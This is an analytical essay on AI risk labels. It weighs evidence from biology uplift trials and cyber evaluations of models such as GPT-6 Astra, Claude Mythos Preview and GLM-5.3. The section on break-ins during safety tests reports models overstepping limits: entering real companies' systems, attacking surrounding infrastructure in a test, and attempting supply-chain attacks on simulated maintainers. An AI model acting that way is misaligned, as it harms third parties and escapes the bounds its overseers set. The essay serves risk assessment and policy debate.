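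Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But some had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, and may have been better at this than an ordinary beginner. The written questions also depended on only ten people.

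This study is good evidence that models can give novices knowledge they wouldn't otherwise find. In the laboratory trial, a similar advantage from many of the same models didn't lead to a detectable increase in completed work. Together, these results make it hard to infer laboratory uplift from a written test, even when a novice takes the test instead of the model.

### Anthropic's trials

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first gave only to selected organisations, in two more written uplift trials similar to the one for Claude Opus 4. One covered virology protocols and the other covered planning a catastrophic biological attack. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that people in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol.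 In the attack-planning trial, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor here, which suggests a difference of about one error may be noise. The improvement with Mythos Preview was larger and is consistent with the written test results. But even the best group's work contained several mistakes, any one of which would have ruined it. Like the Opus 4 trial, these trials tested planning, not laboratory work.

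### The virology test since 2025

The models in the laboratory trial are about a year and a half old. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the evidence that the newest models are better at biology comes mainly from written tests. Of these, the virology troubleshooting test has the longest useful record.

| Model | Released | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Early 2025 | Above 94% of experts | METR |
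| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 48.3% | *Section 2* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First half of 2026 | 57.4% | *Section 2* |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 58% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | SecureBio |
| Experts' average | | About 22% | SecureBio |

SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores, and Anthropic may have handled them differently, so small gaps between their scores mean little. SecureBio's score for GPT-6 Astra is close to the 60% that OpenAI's own results imply when refusals are excluded. An outside group therefore got roughly the same result as the company, though it used the same questions.

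The series shows a real and large improvement in the first half of 2026, followed by a slower one. The three-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra amounts to about ten questions on a 322-question test. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts, so its high score on the original is less likely to come from spotting patterns in how the questions are written. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, it did slightly better on one about human pathogens but worse on one about molecular biology and another about highly specialised knowledge.

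SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several biology tests into one index, and scores on it have risen clearly across generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same company because they refuse more questions.

Independent evidence like this is hard to explain as inflation. Models labelled High in late 2026 do much better on practical virology questions than the models of early 2025, while the experts' score hasn't changed. But o3 already scored far above the average expert when the laboratory trial found no significant gain, so we can't infer from the later increase from 48% to 61% how much more a novice would now achieve.

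Developers rely on written tests partly because they are fast. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, after more than a year of work by a team of four, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. In METR's post, one of the people who ran the trial proposes running a new one about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than it cost to build one well-known set of biology questions, and the post argues that finding people who can run such a study well is a bigger obstacle than cost.

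### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Many people explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results by novices' lack of tacit knowledge, or unwritten practical know-how. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from this view, saying that an untrained person's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge. In this pilot study, Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless test protein, with or without an AI model. Hong and colleagues count it among the earlier studies with no more than ten participants, far too few to measure anything but a very large effect.

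The popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial also supports this view. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination more easily from a demonstration than from text.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with colleagues at SecureBio, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks alone, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and thousands of students, including high-schoolers, enter a biological engineering competition each year. They therefore think it is a mistake to rely on inexperience for security, because doing harm wouldn't necessarily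 require the skills that take years to learn.

The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But only nine of the 153 participants finished all three core tasks after up to 156 hours in the laboratory. The separate skills may be fairly easy to learn but still hard to carry out correctly in sequence.

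A later analysis suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and others at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which people had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work and could do so entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

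The notebooks, however, showed that many people had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice as high as 12 out of 56.

If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. With good advice, the AI group could therefore have gone from slightly behind the internet group on this task to roughly twice as successful. This is a best case, because the people who chose correctly despite poor advice were probably more careful or more able than the others, and might have been better in the laboratory too.

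Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, while the forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to rise only to about 7%. Repeating the trial with enough participants would fairly test these two expectations.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, concluding that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons and disputing that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. But its conclusion rests on examples of what models can do, and the trial shows how much can go wrong between getting an answer and producing a result. Hands-on skill is probably a weaker barrier than the trial's headline result suggests, but the reanalysis doesn't show that the barrier has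 gone away, since most people who chose correctly still failed.

### Recorded attempts at misuse

Reports of real misuse are rare and hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) says it includes five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with work that makes dangerous viruses more harmful, which some scientists do to prepare for pandemics. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one blocked request was for help writing a grant application for such research on a mosquito-borne virus.

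Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". The company blocked the work because missing a real threat could do so much harm, the same reason developers give precautionary labels.

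Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states are doing sensitive work and regularly get around its access controls, not that Claude is about to make biological attacks possible. These researchers have far more expertise than the novices in OpenAI's High threshold. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

National security experts are more worried than this record alone would justify. Bettelheim and Owens cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70% said AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. The survey question combines present and expected danger, so we can't tell from it how many think today's models have crossed the threshold.

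## Have models really crossed the cybersecurity thresholds?

Testers can check a dangerous ability more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. They can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds, for example by taking over an up-to-date browser, without putting anyone at risk. The best-documented case is OpenAI's decision to label GPT-6 Astra Critical.

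### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, dates the first decision to the night before. Based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and kept testing. On September 1, it said that Astra met the threshold.

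Astra had to meet only one of the Critical tier's two conditions, both of which require the model to work without human help. The zero-day condition requires it to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. The attack condition requires it to plan and complete a new kind of attack on a hardened target. A hardened system has extra layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to exploit more than one mistake in the code to get in.

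In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI said it applied the label because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which corresponds to the zero-day condition. Most of the evidence it published that month concerns the same condition. Models had saturated OpenAI's old tests for the High tier, so it retired them and used harder ones.

### A perfect score on known flaws

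ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws, all from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw, the change that fixed it, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. The model has to work out how to exploit the flaw, but it doesn't have to find it.

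The test gives credit for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any commands they choose. OpenAI gave each model five attempts per flaw. A model got full marks for a flaw if any attempt achieved arbitrary code execution. Otherwise, its mark was the share of the 16 achievements it managed across all five attempts.

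Astra scored 100%, even on its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, the July flagship, scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra therefore took control of V8 in at least one of five tries for every flaw. The score doesn't show that every attempt worked, or that Astra could take over a complete browser, which has further defences around V8.

OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra's training data had included descriptions of some of these flaws. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the 2023 flaw it was supposed to use. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that to take control of the program. Such recall would help someone attack an out-of-date browser. But the zero-day condition concerns flaws that nobody has published, so a model can't meet it by recalling published ones.

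ExploitGym, a larger test with 869 known flaws, partly guards against this. It gives no credit for partial progress, and a second AI agent checks that the model used the intended flaw. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges and Sol on 30.3%. A model could still succeed by using a memorized exploit for the intended flaw.

OpenAI made a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%.

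The 100% and 39% scores probably don't measure the same thing, so memory may not account for the whole difference between them. For the new flaws, OpenAI compares how often the models achieved arbitrary code execution. A simple count of flaws solved out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%, and neither 39.0% nor 5.5% is one. The figures are more likely averages over repeated attempts, whereas the original test scores the best of five attempts.

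Suppose that Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every new flaw. With five attempts, it would succeed at least once on

1 − (0.61)⁵ ≈ 92%

of them. If it instead succeeded every time on some flaws and never on the others, extra attempts wouldn't help and the figure would stay at 39%. The best-of-five result could be anywhere between the two, and partial credit would push the score up further. Contamination may therefore explain most of Astra's perfect score on the last few flaws, or a good deal more than that.

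The gap between the models is more informative. Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on the new flaws, which Sol presumably hadn't seen either. On the old flaws, the 100% limit hid much of Astra's lead. We would expect real growth in capability to give the newer model a large lead like this on a test that neither could have memorised.

Astra also led on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The test uses 262 files made from 19 privately developed programs, so the answers shouldn't be in any training data. Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

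While working on the 20 new flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported, so these two discoveries are better evidence that it meets the zero-day condition than the perfect score is.

### A browser and an operating system

In its most relevant tests, OpenAI asked Astra to break into real, widely deployed products, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, using flaws the model had to find itself. Astra had the source code, web access, ordinary security research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper agents working in parallel). OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

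Astra took over the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI reports that when the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

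Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and build a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. An attacker would first need to be able to run programs on the computer, so this is less alarming than an exploit that lets someone break in from outside, although attackers often combine the two.

Astra had a little human help with the browser result, since the experts noticed that the first target was too easy and sent it back. They didn't tell it how to get past the protections that the first target lacked, so the exception seems minor.

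OpenAI also built a test called Sandbox Bench, with 22 challenges based on software similar to what it uses internally. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one. Astra did best against runtimes, the programs that run other programs' code, beating four of five. It beat only five of the 14 programs that read files and one of the three that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI doesn't rely on this software alone for its security, so these successes are stronger evidence that Astra can find new flaws than that it can beat hardened systems.

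### Are two hardened targets "many"?

OpenAI's launch announcement refers to "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems", but the system card describes only one of each. The card presents them as examples of the software Astra attacked and gives no results for any other target in those expert-led tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra failed against several other targets, which would make its two successes less impressive.

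Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a broader sample of tests, which the outside security firm ran in cooperation with OpenAI. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
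|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty ratings are evidently rough, since both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The zeros in the last row don't prove much, because a model that could solve a third of Elite challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, and it concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

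Differences between the tests may explain why that conclusion seems to contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it work on a single target for more than a day, with many helpers. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. One confirmed success is enough to show that Astra can sometimes beat a hardened target, so OpenAI's result is better evidence of that. Irregular's is better evidence about how reliably Astra can do so across many targets.

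| Part of the zero-day condition | Evidence in favour | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Exploits for a browser, an operating system, a database and a phone | Little |
| All severity levels | Flaws ranging from tampering with text messages on a phone to changing any data in a cloud database | Technical details, which the testers are withholding while the makers fix the flaws |
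| Many systems | 86 of Irregular's challenges, though some could involve known flaws | A count of distinct systems that Astra broke into with zero-days |
| Hardened | The browser's official release and the operating system | Any success on Irregular's fully hardened targets |
| Critical systems | Software that a great many people and companies depend on | Published results for systems such as power-grid controls |
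| No human intervention | Experts only supervised | The experts sent Astra back once in the browser test |

On a strict reading, OpenAI had shown by September that Astra could do this to some hardened systems, but had not shown that it could do it to many. The definition gives no number, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that a model able to break into both a modern browser and an operating system could probably break into many less protected systems. But that is an inference, so "meets" is too certain. The evidence was still more than enough to justify Critical safeguards.

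GPT-5.6 Sol's High label is easier to defend. A model can meet the High threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, and Sol solved 15% of Irregular's challenges on real systems. A tool with that success rate can still save an attacker a lot of labour if attempts take little effort and successes are easy to recognise. Sol also completed six of Irregular's ten simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, while Astra completed nine.

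### The UK government's hardest test

The evidence for the attack condition came later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. On these networks, a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in sequence and recover when something fails.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI planted a route for attackers to find. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models with their cyber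 safeguards switched off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the typical times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours cited in Constantin's headline and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

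AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. It pointed to the attack condition in particular, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. They also formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do in its ranges.

AISI's agreement carries more weight than that of an assessor who reruns a developer's own tests, because AISI designed this test itself and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6 Astra, the same model OpenAI had labelled three months earlier, also passed, so the result is evidence about the original decision as well as the newer model.

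Even so, Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders already inside. That matters for a definition that requires an attack from start to finish. AISI plans to test the break-in and the later stages separately in its next version.

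The range also had automatic defences but no security staff to notice the intruder and respond. Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters. On Irregular's detection-evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so the skill that human defenders would have tested hardly improved between the two models. The lack of staff probably helped Astra more than the lack of internet access hurt it, though nobody has tested this.

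Twelve successes out of twelve are also weaker evidence about other networks than they seem, because every run was on the same small network, without cloud systems or real users. If we treat the runs as independent, they suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. But for estimating what share of companies Astra could break into, they amount to a sample of one.

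But AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. The December results are stronger evidence that the attack condition was met than OpenAI's September tests were for the zero-day condition. Given these results, it is still somewhat debatable whether a network without defenders is a "hardened target", but it is much harder to argue that OpenAI gave Astra the label because it had lowered its standards.

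### Was this a sudden jump?

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report, says the speed of the models' improvement surprised AISI, which built the test. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The NCSC published a response the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

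In June, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that there had been no sudden jump in capability. Meserole (2026) pointed out in *The AI Security Landscape* that an AI agent had found and fixed an unknown flaw in SQLite, a common database program, as early as summer 2024. In 2025, Berkeley researchers used leading models to find 15 zero-days, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. On this account, models that find serious flaws in large numbers continue a two-year trend.

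Meserole also cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. The forecast was fairly accurate, but SWE-bench measures ordinary programming, so the scores are only indirect evidence of hacking ability.

AISI's own measurements fit the trend less closely. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview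 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off or the start of a new trend.

Meserole testified before Astra existed publicly, so his argument can't settle whether Astra was a jump. That question doesn't matter much for the labels, because models that improve steadily will also cross a fixed threshold eventually, and OpenAI had predicted in April 2025 that this would happen soon. If Meserole is right, the models' progress is roughly enough to explain the spread of High labels in cybersecurity, without any change in how developers apply the labels.

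### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' systems during tests by the developers or their partners. In the incident that OpenAI discusses most, agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

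These incidents show that models can break into real companies without anyone intending it, but they support the labels less strongly than they seem to. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models got in by basic means, which a much weaker model might also have managed. The Critical threshold is about hardened targets and new methods, so a break-in at a poorly protected company doesn't show that a model has crossed it.

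The incidents are better evidence about whether models stay within the limits of their task. OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a very hard problem and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in about half of the trials, and Astra never did. In an AISI evaluation, however, Astra tried to attack simulated volunteers who maintain open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In another simulation, with 54,218 tasks, testers recorded 34 warnings of the more serious kinds for Astra and 73 for Sol.

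A model's tier describes what it can do, so good behaviour doesn't lower the tier. But if two models are equally capable, the better-behaved one is likely to cause less harm.

### What happened to real software

If models have become much better at finding flaws, the number of recorded flaws should rise, and it has. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

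A steady 1.4% may sound reassuring, but it means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. With round totals of 50,000 in one year and 100,000 in the next:

- 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 exploited flaws.
- 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws.
- If attackers had ignored all 50,000 extra flaws, the number would have stayed at 700 and the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

So the extra flaws don't seem to be mostly trivial ones that no attacker would bother with. The real increase could be somewhat larger or smaller, since 1.4% is approximate. The 2026 total was also incomplete, and attackers had less time to use flaws reported in the autumn.

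Doubling the number of exploited flaws doesn't necessarily double the damage. A flaw counts as exploited whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. If 700 flaws affect an average of 100 victims each, the total is 70,000 victims. If 1,400 flaws affect an average of 40 each, perhaps because companies install fixes faster, the total is only 56,000. These victim numbers are invented, but to measure the real damage we need to know how many people each flaw harmed, and how badly.

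Finding a flaw can also prevent damage, because once someone reports it, the software's maker can fix it before criminals discover it. But attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, which leaves anyone slow to install the fix worse off. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

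That had changed by November 24, when the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. It was mainly worried about organisations that hadn't taken basic precautions.

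The rise in attacks is real harm, and it fits the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate at larger scale. It is closer to the scaled-up cyber operations in OpenAI's High tier, and is not the kind of harm described in the Critical tier. But even the High tier specifies reasonably well-defended targets or flaws that matter in practice, and many of these victims had left well-known weaknesses open.

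Astra had been available for less than three months by then, and OpenAI had limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. We would therefore expect few sophisticated attacks whether or not the Critical label is right. The strongest evidence for the label would be a series of break-ins at well-protected organisations through previously unknown flaws, especially if investigators could trace the work to a model rather than to a skilled human team.

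## Do the labels separate stronger models from weaker ones?

If the labels follow capability, developers should withhold them from weak models, and two equally strong models should get the same label even if different companies made them. OpenAI's labels for its GPT-5.6 family seem to fail the first test. When OpenAI previewed the family in June 2026, it treated the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the small, fast Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it had never before given the smaller models in a family a High label in any domain.

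Luna, the cheapest model, is weak only compared with Sol and Terra, so sharing a label with the flagship doesn't show that the label is easy to get. To find out whether OpenAI loosened its standard, we need to compare Luna with older models, including some that OpenAI left below High.

### Luna against the older flagships

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model attacks a vulnerable program or server to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI tested the family on 63 challenges that it chose because GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, rarely solved them even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored highest, at 96.7%, followed by Terra, the previous flagship GPT-5.5, Luna, and GPT-5.4.

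OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so it could hardly have withheld the label from a model that beat one of them. The order was similar on ExploitGym, the larger test of known software flaws. Luna scored about the same as GPT-5.4, Terra scored about the same as GPT-5.5, and Sol scored higher than all of them.

A looser standard would result in a High label on a model weaker than one OpenAI had previously left below High. The last flagship it left below High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Luna is very probably better at hacking than GPT-5.2, since it beat GPT-5.4, a later model. The capture-the-flag set slightly favors new models over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI picked the challenges that model had failed, but the bias should be smaller in comparisons with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

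The biology tests separate the three models much less clearly. All three beat the virology threshold of 31%, with Sol highest at 55.5%, and all three missed the threshold on ProtocolQA. Terra did best on the tacit knowledge test, at 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. That test has only 60 questions, so Terra's score has a standard error of about five percentage points, and its small lead over Sol could be chance. The best scores on this test and on TroubleshootingBench were both lower than GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI thinks these differences may be noise on saturated tests.

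The models share a label in both domains, but for different reasons. All of them are above the threshold for the label in cybersecurity, where the tests can still rank them. In biology, the tests can hardly rank the models, and OpenAI labelled the whole family as a precaution.

OpenAI also used test results from Sol, the strongest of the three models, to rule out the Critical tier for Terra and Luna too. Sol had days of computing time to attack widely used, well-protected software and never produced a complete exploit, and Terra and Luna were less capable than Sol in OpenAI's other cyber tests. The inference is reasonable if Sol is at least as good as the other two at everything that matters for an attack, which seems likely but isn't guaranteed.

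### How much one tier can hide

A tier sets a minimum, so models with the same label can differ a lot in capability. Irregular's FrontierCyber results for several OpenAI models illustrate the range. OpenAI published the July counts, and the September counts come from Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Cyber tier | Challenges solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (July test) | High | 11 of 205 | 5% |
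| GPT-5.6 Sol (July test) | High | 19 of 197 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September test) | High | 34 of 226 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September test) | Critical | 86 of 226 | 38% |

The largest gap is between the best High model and the Critical one, as we would expect if the tiers mark real differences. But the table is only a rough comparison. Sol's share rose from 10% to 15% between the two tests, so changes in the challenges or the test software account for some of the variation.

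The UK AI Security Institute found large differences in performance within the High tier too. Sol completed The Last Ones, the easier of the institute's simulated company networks, in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the difference. Still, Sol might be much more useful to an attacker than GPT-5.5, and no one could tell that from the High label they share.

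The labels on OpenAI's two November models differ only in AI self-improvement, where GPT-6.2 Astra is High and GPT-6.2 Sol is not. Labels separate models best when the threshold is close to what the strongest current models can do. Once the smallest model in a family has passed the threshold, the label no longer helps identify the stronger members.

### Models that developers left unlabelled

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such models, so before releasing them OpenAI imitated an attacker by training the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version stayed below High. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had labelled ChatGPT agent High in biology, so it was not giving every release that label.

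OpenAI had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because a High label would have required safeguards that are very hard to maintain on a model people run themselves. But the decision was at least consistent with an earlier one, because the retrained model did worse than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model from that spring, which OpenAI had also left below High.

The decision on o3 is harder to reconcile with later ones, because the model had already beaten nearly all the human experts on the virology test. OpenAI considers several tests together, so one high score need not determine the rating. Still, o3 would be an excellent older model to retest under OpenAI's current biology assessment. If it were rated High, the decision on gpt-oss might also need review.

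Anthropic's labels also reached its larger models before its smaller ones. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4. By September it was applying them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in October it released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 without them. Anthropic described Haiku 4.5 as about as good at coding as Sonnet 4, so two models of similar general ability both went without ASL-3 protections, although coding ability is a poor guide to ability in biology.

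A fixed threshold would produce this sequence as cheaper models catch up with older flagships. A company that labelled every new release would have labelled Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss too.

### A strong model with no tier

The labels do much worse on the second test, whether equally strong models share a label, once the comparison includes developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and then released its weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's September comparison of the model with Claude Mythos Preview, concluded that both are good at building complete exploits without human help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12%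 of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and a finding that a freely available rival model is dangerous also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Other testers broadly agree with the finding, however. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. That fits Anthropic's result fairly well, because Anthropic said GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, which was already five months old and no longer Anthropic's best model.

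eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Zhipu's own scores for GLM-5.3, which suggest that the model is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of the newer Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

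Irregular found a larger gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed seven of 11 in July, and GPT-6 Astra later completed nine of ten, although the sets of scenarios weren't identical.

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws may come from memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a separate Irregular test in which the model had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Code the model recalled from training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs the recalled code provided an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memory casts more doubt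 on the absolute scores than on the comparison between models.

Zhipu doesn't appear to have given GLM-5.3 a risk tier. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Zhipu and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and Zhipu is not among them.

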